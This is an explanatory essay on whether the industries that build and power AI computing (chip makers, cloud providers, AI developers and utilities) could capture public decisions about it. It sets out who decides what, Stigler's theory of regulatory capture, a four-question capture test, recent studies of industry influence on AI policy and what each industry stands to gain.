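# Could the Industries That Build and Power AI Computing Capture Its Priorities?

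## AI computing infrastructure and who decides what it is for

AI computing infrastructure is the chips, data centres, networks and power supply that companies use to train and run AI models. It provides compute, meaning computing capacity or an amount of it. A small number of companies design the chips, own the buildings and sell the electricity. Public bodies make many of the other decisions, such as which countries may buy the chips and what share of the cost of a new power line households pay through their bills. Economists and political scientists call it capture when an industry, by its own action, steers such decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. Whether the industries behind AI could do that depends first on what the decisions are and who makes them.

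Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that a technical system becomes infrastructure when other people organise their work around it and can no longer replace it without serious disruption. A badly sited power plant, or a chip supply that went to the wrong buyers, is much harder to undo than a badly chosen app, which is easy to delete.

### One request, from the chatbot to the power plant

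Suppose a lawyer asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a contract. Anthropic is an AI developer, meaning it trains the model, sets the terms for using it and charges customers for it. OpenAI, Google and Meta do the same with their own models. The lawyer's laptop sends the contract to a computer that Anthropic probably rents.

Cloud providers rent out compute from their own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this business, and younger firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius specialise in renting out AI chips. Anthropic's suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to the trade publication Forkast. The SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), though either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

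The request might go to Memphis, Tennessee. Verdict reports that Anthropic arranged to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity there, at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. That is roughly the average draw of 250,000 American homes. A data centre is a large shed full of racks. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, lists its contents in *Energy demand from AI*: servers, storage and networking equipment, plus cooling, batteries and backup generators that are necessary but rarely run. The racks are getting denser very quickly. The agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 a single advanced rack, the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak demand of 65 households.

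Inside the servers, AI chips do the arithmetic that turns the lawyer's contract into a summary. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, though it has competitors, including AMD and the in-house chips of Google and Amazon. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's chips using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. AI chips also need fast memory, which comes from three firms: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an investor in Anthropic, calls all three the developer's "strategic infrastructure partners". Memory is currently in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

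A utility delivers the electricity, usually as a monopoly with regulated prices. In Memphis, the city owns the utility, which buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation that runs both power plants and the regional transmission grid. This arrangement is unusual. In northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, an investor-owned utility, Dominion Energy, delivers most of the power, and a separate grid operator, PJM Interconnection, balances supply and demand across all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia. Utilities own some of the plants on that grid, and independent producers such as Constellation and Vistra own others and sell into PJM's markets.

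Some developers are trying to avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a count by the research firm Cleanview in which a third of planned American data centres would have their own supply, mostly from natural gas. But only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects have begun clearing land or building, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. The agency also finds that these sites need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand to keep the supply reliable. It says most data centres would still rather connect to the grid.

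Several companies work in more than one layer. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents them out and trains its own models. SpaceX merged with the AI developer xAI in 2026, so in Memphis Anthropic is renting from a rival. Anthropic also has plans for its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a summary of Nvidia's latest filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A rule that affects one layer may therefore help one part of a company and hurt another, so it is risky to treat "the chip industry" or "the cloud industry" as having a single interest.

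### The scale of the build-out

In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it, about 93%. A small group of customers, the largest cloud companies (known as hyperscalers), accounted for $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary.

Those customers are spending at a rate with few precedents. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. Their guidance for all of 2026 totals between $720 billion and $740 billion, with Amazon highest at about $220 billion. AI explains most of the growth, though Amazon's total also covers warehouses and delivery. According to the IEA, the capital spending of five technology companies now exceeds the world's investment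 in oil and gas production.

In a filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, most of it for compute and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. An amendment a week later raised the figure to $900.9 billion. The payments run to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

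Adding these sums together would count some of the same money more than once. Anthropic's rent is a cloud provider's revenue, and the part the provider spends on chips is also Nvidia's revenue. The figures show that the money passes through only a few companies.

Electricity use can be measured without double-counting, and data centres' share of it is still modest globally. The IEA estimates that they used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and will use about 3% in 2030. In the United States the share is already higher, at roughly 4.5% (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and Newkirk, 2026) projects 11.8% by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process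 payments. Consumption is growing fastest at AI-focused sites, where it rose 50% in 2025, against 17% for data centres as a whole, according to the IEA.

How much data centres add to electricity demand matters more to grid planners than the share they already use. American electricity demand was nearly flat for most of two decades, and the IEA now expects data centres to account for almost half of the increase to 2030.

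### Five decisions and who takes them

Five decisions determine the priorities of this system: how much to build, where to build it, who may use it, who pays and who inspects. Companies and their customers settle part of each decision by contract. In the United States, half a dozen kinds of public body, which answer to different people, decide the rest.

Private companies mostly decide how much AI computing capacity to build, and the decision is speculative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, EconoTimes reports. Supply can matter as much as ambition. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering late. Its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings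 are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

Public bodies influence how much computing gets built mainly through decisions about electricity. In Memphis, xAI needed approval from TVA's board in 2024 before Colossus could draw 150 megawatts from the grid. In states where investor-owned utilities still own power plants, a state utility commission decides whether a utility may build another one and recover the cost from customers. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in about ten. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, and it approves the rules by which operators such as PJM run their markets and connect new plants. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Congress has a less direct influence, through tax law and subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act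 of 2022, for example, set aside $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States.

A company chooses where to build based on cheap land, fast network links and, above all, early access to power. It then needs permission from officials who may never have dealt with a technology company. County and city planning boards, and the elected councils above them, decide on zoning and land use. State or local regulators issue air permits for generators and turbines; the county health department did so for the gas turbines at Colossus. State legislatures compete for projects by offering tax exemptions. The IEA says that the number of applications is straining planning systems and that communities increasingly object.

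Inside the United States, prices and contracts almost entirely determine who can use AI computing. When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides which customers get them first, and cloud providers decide whom to serve. The government supplies little computing itself, though the National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives academic researchers some access. The government has more control over sales abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress can tighten or loosen, the Commerce Department can require a licence to sell advanced chips to particular countries and can refuse to grant one. As a sign of the stakes, Nvidia's forecast for its next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre compute in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary.

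A data-centre company pays for its own building and chips, but it shares the electricity network with everyone else. If it is a large load, meaning a customer big enough to require new grid equipment or new power plants, someone has to decide how to divide the costs. State commissions set the retail prices that households and businesses pay, which determines the split between a data centre and its neighbours. FERC does the equivalent for interstate transmission and wholesale power. A legislature that exempts servers from sales tax also decides who pays, since the state must then raise the money elsewhere or do without it. The IEA points out that on a grid with spare capacity, a new data centre can even lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales, and it calls the allocation of costs "ultimately up to policymakers".

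The division of authority between these bodies can change. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider taking charge of how large loads connect to the transmission grid, a matter that states had largely regarded as theirs. A company that expects unfavorable treatment from one regulator has a reason to care which regulator has jurisdiction.

Fire marshals, electrical inspectors and air-quality officials inspect data centre buildings, and the Commerce Department investigates suspected breaches of export controls. There is little public inspection of the computation itself, meaning who is running what on how many chips, and customers rely mostly on contracts and private audits. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not provide for inspections of data centres. Outsiders must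 partly guess even at electricity use. Smith and colleagues based their estimates on equipment shipment data, and the IEA tracks construction by satellite while asking technology companies for more systematic disclosure.

China divides the work differently. In 2022 its central planners approved a national scheme, usually translated as "Eastern Data, Western Computing", that designated eight regions as computing hubs and steered data centres towards the interior, where land and power are cheaper. State-owned companies run the grid, and state-owned telecoms firms build many of the data centres, alongside private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The European Union's approach falls between the two. It plans to share the cost of "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites, with member states and private investors. Herrera treats these sites as a test of who gets access to compute and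 who becomes dependent on it. A larger public role gives governments more of the five decisions, but doesn't by itself stop suppliers from influencing them.

In the United States, at least, a chip maker does not need to capture anyone to sell more chips to Amazon. Influence over government would matter for public decisions: whether the Commerce Department licenses a shipment to Shanghai, what FERC requires for grid connections, how a state commission divides the bill for a transmission line, whether a legislature grants a tax exemption, how a county board votes on a rezoning, and whether any future law lets inspectors see what the chips are computing.

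## What capture means and how to recognise it

A utility that persuades a state commission to approve a new power line has influenced a public decision, but it has captured that decision only if the approval benefited the utility and harmed the public, and the commission would have decided differently without the utility's influence. Both conditions are hard to establish, and people often allege capture without showing that either holds. The classic theory of capture is of limited help because it mainly explains why industries seek favours from government and why they so often get them.

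### Why a small industry can beat a large public

Economists usually trace the idea of regulatory capture to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, who taught at the University of Chicago, was arguing against colleagues who assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. He thought that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which operates "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

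Governments can compel people to act and companies cannot, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power. It can ask for money, such as the air-mail subsidies that US airlines collected whether or not they carried mail. It can ask the government to keep out new competitors. It can seek policies that hold back substitutes for its product or make complements cheaper, which is why airlines supported federal spending on airports. Finally, it can ask officials to fix prices.

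Stigler offered an explanation for why industries often seek rules when they could ask for cash. American oil refiners benefited from import quotas that cost the country about $5 billion a year. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to them, but new firms would have entered the business to share the cash. The quotas protected the refiners already in it. He expected an industry to prefer cash only where extra supply was slow to appear.

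To get any of this, an industry must offer a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money or jobs for party workers. The people who bear the cost rarely offer as much. According to a 2021 essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler drew here on the economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

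Suppose a decision moves $1 billion a year from America's roughly 130 million households to five firms. Each household loses about $7.70, and each firm gains $200 million. If a household spent an afternoon reading the regulator's filings, its time would be worth more than the money it could save. If winning the decision takes a $10 million campaign, any one of the firms could pay for it alone and still be $190 million ahead after a year. Households could match that campaign for less than eight cents each. But a household benefits from a successful campaign whether or not it contributes, so most would let others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem.

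An industry is less likely to win favourable rules when the losers are also few and well organised. American states with a lot of livestock were slower to license veterinarians, which fits Stigler's expectation that farmers, an identifiable group of customers, would resist a measure that raised their bills. A large manufacturer fighting an increase in its electricity price is in much the same position.

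Stigler's most detailed test concerned trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. By the early 1930s every state limited truck weights. Stigler compared the limits with the number of trucks on farms, the average length of railway hauls and the quality of the roads. Trucks threatened railways most on short hauls, and states where hauls were short did set tighter limits. The three factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station but 7,000 if it served two or more, which leaves little doubt that the railways had asked for the rules. Yet states with better roads allowed heavier four-wheel trucks, as a legislature trying to protect its highways would also have done, so even Stigler's evidence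 points to public interests as well as private ones.

Later economists still accepted that industries can capture regulation, but became more cautious about how often they do. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts Sam Peltzman's point that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. For instance, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear that cost more easily than a small one. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that powerful private interests distort regulation, but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

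### Kinds and degrees of capture

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, distinguishes between a narrow and a broad sense of capture. In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that supervises it. This definition fits an electric utility and its state commission, and Dal Bó gives utilities particular attention. In the broad sense, special interests can capture any kind of state action, including taxes and foreign policy. Analysing AI computing infrastructure requires the broad sense, because legislatures, county boards and the Commerce Department make many of the decisions, and most of the companies that want something from them are not regulated monopolies.

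Capture also comes in degrees. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), the main modern book on the subject, distinguishes weak capture, which makes regulation worse but leaves the public better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with none. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public $100 million in net benefits without interference. If an industry waters the rule down until it brings $40 million, the capture is weak. If the industry turns it into a barrier against cheaper rivals, so that it costs the public $20 million more than it brings, the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss, the book's editors, think strong capture is far less common. The distinction suits protective rules better than subsidies. A tax exemption for servers has no protective purpose to water down, so the useful comparison is between granting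 it and not granting it.

The degree of capture matters because people use capture as an argument for less regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, favors leaving AI mostly to existing, general law, partly because of the risk that large technology companies will shape new rules. But Carpenter, in an essay republished by ProMarket, argues that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a regulator. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes industries that allege capture to defeat rules they dislike.

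*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture does not require bribery. James Kwak, a law professor, described a subtler process in "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis", his chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. He thought that financial regulators identified with bankers as a group, knew them socially, deferred to their status and came to see the world as they did. A regulator in that position could sincerely deny being influenced.

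Companies can also capture a regulator through information. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls it information capture when well-funded participants submit so much technical material that they gain the advantage in a rulemaking. In other cases, a company gains when information is withheld. In one family of models that Dal Bó reviews, a legislature relies on a regulator to find out what a utility's service really costs. If the true cost is low, the utility wants the regulator to withhold that fact so that prices stay higher, and it can afford to reward the regulator with up to the extra profit that results.

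### The capture test

Reiss (2014) complains that the label "capture" is so negative that it hinders clear thinking. Carpenter and Moss worry more about standards of proof. They compare the typical accusation of capture to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a son quarrelling with his father a few days before the father's death. The police would have good reason to investigate the son, but not nearly enough evidence to convict him.

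One of the best-known pieces of evidence for capture has this weakness. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

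In a chapter of his own, Carpenter set out what a full demonstration of capture would need. His requirements can be turned into four questions, which together make a capture test:

1. What did the public interest require, on a stated view that others can contest?
2. Did the decision depart from it, in the industry's favour?
3. Did the industry act to bring that about?
4. Would the decision have been the same without the industry's action?

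A charge of capture is justified only if the decision departed from the public interest, the industry pushed for that departure, and the decision would have been different without the push.

People will disagree about the public interest. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve and got fourteen different goals, although experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned preventing harm. Carpenter suggests using the purpose of a statute that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That standard is public, but it fails if the industry helped to write the statute, and it is little help in judging a county rezoning. An accuser can instead state a principle, such as "customers who cause a grid cost should pay it", preferably before looking at the outcome. Someone who thinks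 the whole region benefits from a new data centre may reject the principle, but both sides will know what they disagree about.

Capture requires an identifiable act by the industry, such as a filing, a donation, a private meeting or a job offer. A bad decision is not enough on its own. Carpenter notes that a rule whose costs exceed its benefits may simply be inefficient, and Wei and colleagues exclude policy failures in which companies played no part.

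The fourth question is usually the hardest, because nobody can observe what the decision would have been without the lobbying. Carpenter and Moss give an example from workplace safety. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the rule could also have survived because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public supported it. Better evidence might come from comparing similar states where the industry lobbied in only one, from drafts written before and after a meeting, or from an official's record before the industry took an interest. Such evidence usually makes capture seem more or less likely but does not settle the question.

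### Four hard cases

An industry can lobby for something the public needs. Suppose a utility lobbies hard for a transmission line, the commission approves it, and demand arrives just as the utility forecast. The public needed the line, so there was no capture, no matter how much the utility spent on hospitality. But approving a line usually involves several decisions, and each should be judged separately. The utility may be right that the region needs the line and wrong that households should pay for most of it.

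Officials sometimes agree with an industry before anyone lobbies them. A commissioner might have argued for building power plants ahead of demand long before anyone planned a data centre in the state. A utility's campaign would not have caused that commissioner's vote, but it may have helped put the commissioner in office. Stigler expected industries to respond to an unhelpful politician by working to elect a more obliging one. Looking for cultural capture means going back further, to how the official came to hold those views. But if agreeing with an industry always counts as evidence of some earlier influence, no official who agrees with one could ever be cleared. The accuser needs to name a particular act, such as a donation or an appointment, and show that it made a difference.

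When rival firms take opposite sides, as the railways and the truckers did, the industry has no single position, so anyone alleging capture has to say which firms won and at whose expense. Rivalry can help the public, because each side has a reason to expose the other's weak arguments. It can also leave the public out, if two companies fight over how to divide a benefit while agreeing that ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated prices, should fund it. When several companies lobby for the same thing, it makes more sense to ask what would have happened if none of them had lobbied than to consider each company separately. If five companies seek the same tax exemption, removing any one of them would probably change nothing, so judging them separately would lead to the conclusion that none of the five is responsible.

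Capture is hardest to recognise when an elected government wants the build-out for its own reasons. Suppose a governor wins office on a promise to attract data centres and then signs a tax exemption that data-centre companies requested. This alone doesn't seem to be capture, because the voters got what they chose and the governor might well have signed the exemption without the request. It could be capture if the companies had financed the campaign, or if their lawyers had drafted an exemption far more generous than the promise required. A government may also favour companies because it depends on their investment, whether or not they lobby. Political scientists call this structural power, and it falls outside the definition of capture used here, which requires the industry to act.

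### What researchers have found in AI policy

Recent research on capture in AI policy mostly covers rules for AI models and the companies that make them, with much less on chips and power lines. It shows which methods of influence to look for, but provides little evidence about whether they work.

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and control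 of information in 9. Experts identified donations and gifts as important at the time in only four interviews.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. That reverses the classic story, in which established firms want strict rules that keep newcomers out. Only three interviews touched on competition, and in one an economist said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

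Interviews suit the subject because much lobbying happens in private, and anonymous insiders can describe it. But Wei and colleagues interviewed a small, non-random sample, and showing people a list of mechanisms may have prompted some of their answers. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules specific to general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about capture in enforcement.

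Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a much more alarming conclusion by a different method. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team counted 249 instances of these mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the 100 articles.

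The 89% figure comes from a sample of journalism about AI regulation, so it does not measure how many AI policy decisions show signs of capture. The choice of articles also made a large difference. The coders found lobbying in 40% of the forum articles but in only 3% of the Reuters ones. For the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry jobs, the figures were 24% and 5%. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

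Some of the mechanisms would not count as capture even if everyone agreed they were present. One of the most common categories, "elusion of law", covers companies that break existing laws or stretch their meaning. That may do more harm than capture, but it does not require any official to decide in the company's favour. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They still urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than their coding supports. The catalogue is more useful for deciding where to investigate.

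Public comments provide more direct evidence of what companies tell regulators. Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. After removing duplicates, supplementary material and anything shorter than two pages, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

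Business comments cited fewer sources than we would expect if businesses were overwhelming regulators with evidence. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

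This is a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it appears. Wagner was concerned with the volume of information, but the main comparison holds comment length constant. Businesses also submitted more of the comments than any other group, 709 of the 2,664. Citations are a poor measure of private knowledge, because a utility's own demand forecast could decide a case without citing any sources. And businesses can leave the formal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms.

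Tran and colleagues could not follow the comments through to final rules, because many of the proceedings have not produced any. The earlier research they summarise had mixed findings on that stage. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that businesses disproportionately influenced final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a company's comment mainly to protect itself in court.

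Researchers cannot answer the fourth question of the capture test by interviewing people or coding news articles. An interviewee can say that a company lobbied against a clause and that the clause disappeared, but may not know whether the legislator had already decided to drop it. A news article covers only what a reporter learned, so it may miss quiet successes and overrepresent public fights that the company lost. More interviews or articles would not solve these problems. Researchers would have to follow individual decisions and compare them with similar ones in which the industry did not intervene.

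### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that the industries behind AI computing could capture its priorities rests on five premises:

- P1: A few industries gain far more from some priorities than from others.
- P2: Public decisions help to settle those priorities.
- P3: The industries can move those decisions.
- P4: The result departs from the public interest.
- P5: Rivals, voters, courts and watchdogs do not correct it.

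P1 and P2 establish a motive and an opportunity, and many accusations of capture rest on those alone. P3 depends on the third and fourth questions of the capture test (what the industry did and whether it mattered). P4 depends on the first two (what the public interest required and whether the decision departed from it). Because P3 is a claim about ability, a single lost campaign would not refute it, but a long record of losing on one kind of decision would be strong evidence against it.

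All five premises have to hold for the same decision. It would not be enough to show that chip makers can influence export rules and that households pay too much for power lines, because those are separate decisions. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. The real figure could be higher because the premises are not independent. For example, an industry with enough money to sway a legislature may also have enough to outlast its critics in court.

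P5 is easy to overlook because accounts of lobbying often end when the company gets what it wanted. Courts can still strike down an agency's decision, and voters can remove the officials who made it. Other industries also have lobbyists, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI threatens the economic interests of established groups such as lawyers, media companies, healthcare and finance. Their opposition could restrain the AI industry, or it could shift policy to favour a different private interest and leave the public no better off.

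## What chip, cloud, software and energy firms gain

P1 is the premise that a few industries gain far more from some priorities than from others. It is the easiest of the five premises to check, because companies publish their profits and regulators publish much about prices and returns. The gains differ by industry. For example, high chip prices increase Nvidia's profits but raise costs for cloud providers.

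### Chip makers

Nvidia's profit depends on how many chips it sells and how much of the price it keeps. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported that 74.8% of revenue was left after the direct cost of making its products. At that gross margin, an extra $10 billion of sales brings in about $7.5 billion before research, other overheads and tax. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter and a gross margin of 71% to 72%, according to secwatch.observer. Each percentage point of margin on that revenue is worth about $1.3 billion.

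Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to its suppliers, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. At the latest quarter's rate, its production costs would take more than three years to reach that amount. A slower build-out would reduce Nvidia's new sales, and if its sales stopped growing, it could also have to pay for parts and factory capacity that it couldn't use soon.

A chip maker usually gains from open export markets, but how much it gains depends on supply. If factories have spare capacity, new buyers abroad mean more sales. In a shortage, new buyers mostly push up prices and let the chip maker choose among customers. Outsiders would struggle to use Nvidia's accounts to work out the value of its exports. In 2025 the company switched from sorting sales by customers' billing addresses to sorting them by the country where customers are headquartered, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia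 faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Under the new method, a chip that an American company buys for a data centre in Malaysia counts as an American sale.

Nvidia's biggest customers include Google and Amazon, which design their own chips and might one day need fewer of Nvidia's. Sales to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and industrial firms, nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion. Nvidia therefore has good reason to help customers that don't make chips, or that could choose a rival's, and it does so partly by investing in them.

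### Investments that come back as orders

In November 2025 Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Nvidia pays Anthropic for a stake, Anthropic pays Microsoft for compute, and Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips, so some of the money returns to Nvidia.

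The two investments could cover up to half of Anthropic's $30 billion. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

If $12 billion of the $30 billion goes to Nvidia, about $9 billion of that would be gross profit at its current margin. That is nearly as much as the most Nvidia agreed to invest, and it would still own the stake. But the profit is a result of the investment only if the investment changed what Anthropic bought. Anthropic also runs its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon. Nvidia gained sales if the deal moved work from those chips to its own, but it gained only a stake in a customer if Anthropic would have rented Nvidia's chips anyway.

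Suppliers have financed their customers before. In the late 1990s Lucent and other makers of telecoms equipment lent heavily to new phone and internet companies, then lost money when many of those companies failed. Nvidia has a stake in Anthropic rather than a loan to it, but in a downturn Nvidia could still lose orders and see its investment fall in value at the same time. The stake also gives Nvidia a direct interest in rules for AI models, which would otherwise affect it only through demand for chips.

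### Cloud providers

A cloud provider pays for its buildings and servers whether or not anyone uses them. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion a year to own and staff, and would earn $1.5 billion after electricity costs if customers rented all of it. It would lose $100 million a year at 60% occupancy and make $200 million at 80%. Before it builds, a provider wants cheap land, quick permits and early access to power. Afterwards, it still wants these for its next site but would rather its rivals didn't get them, because their new capacity could leave its own servers idle.

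Cloud providers also gain if customers find it hard to leave. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, found that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the market for basic cloud computing in Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google, in third place, had between 5% and 10%.

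Customers may also stay because they are satisfied, and many told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation they were getting. But the regulator also found obstacles to switching. Providers charged customers egress fees to move their data out. Each provider's services have their own features and interfaces, so a customer that leaves may have to rewrite software and retrain staff. The CMA also found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and competition would normally push such returns down. It did not calculate an overcharge, but it said that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would be paying about £500 million a year too much.

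Most of this evidence concerns ordinary business computing. The CMA found that AI had not yet changed competition between cloud providers much, and that only a few customers, mainly AI developers, were renting AI chips. A large developer is in a stronger position than a typical business. Anthropic, for example, already buys from four suppliers and can use the competition between them to negotiate.

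The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft had "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board chose voluntary steps instead, as the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains. Both companies agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, and to allow 180 days for the move. They also agreed to charge no more than cost when customers transfer data between clouds they use side by side, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

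Some of these concessions were less generous than they looked. Microsoft had already capped charges for many such transfers at cost, in line with the EU's Data Act, and AWS had published details of its data formats to comply with the same law.

The outcome benefited both companies, which avoided binding rules on their cloud businesses, at least for a while. Tech Policy Press points out that the board departed from its own inquiry's recommendation, but that does not amount to capture. The government had told the CMA to use its powers in ways that support growth, and the board said its approach would bring results fastest. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision. The board also opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, partly because it had seen no material progress on how Microsoft licenses that software to rival clouds.

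Six months later the CMA found that both companies had cut their fees but needed to do more. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching*, reports that the CMA wants customers to be able to manage logins and access across different clouds more easily. A full cloud investigation remains possible, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The European Commission went further in December 2026, when it ordered both companies to make their cloud services comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act. It said that proprietary technical features lock customers in (Woollacott, *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*, 2026).

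### AI developers

An AI developer gains from cheap compute and from getting it early. On compute commitments of about $900 billion, the size of Anthropic's, a 1% lower price saves $9 billion. A developer that has to wait six months for chips or power may release its model after a rival has signed up the customers.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. On $10 billion of eligible spending, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion to whoever owned the equipment. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud provider would benefit only if competition made the provider pass on some of the saving.

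A developer with a long fixed-price contract has less to gain from cheaper compute, and it could lose ground to a newcomer that signs later and pays less. It might even welcome policies that keep compute scarce, though this is a deduction from the contracts, and developers have not asked for such policies.

People often suspect large developers of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. If complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would have to spend 20%, and might not survive.

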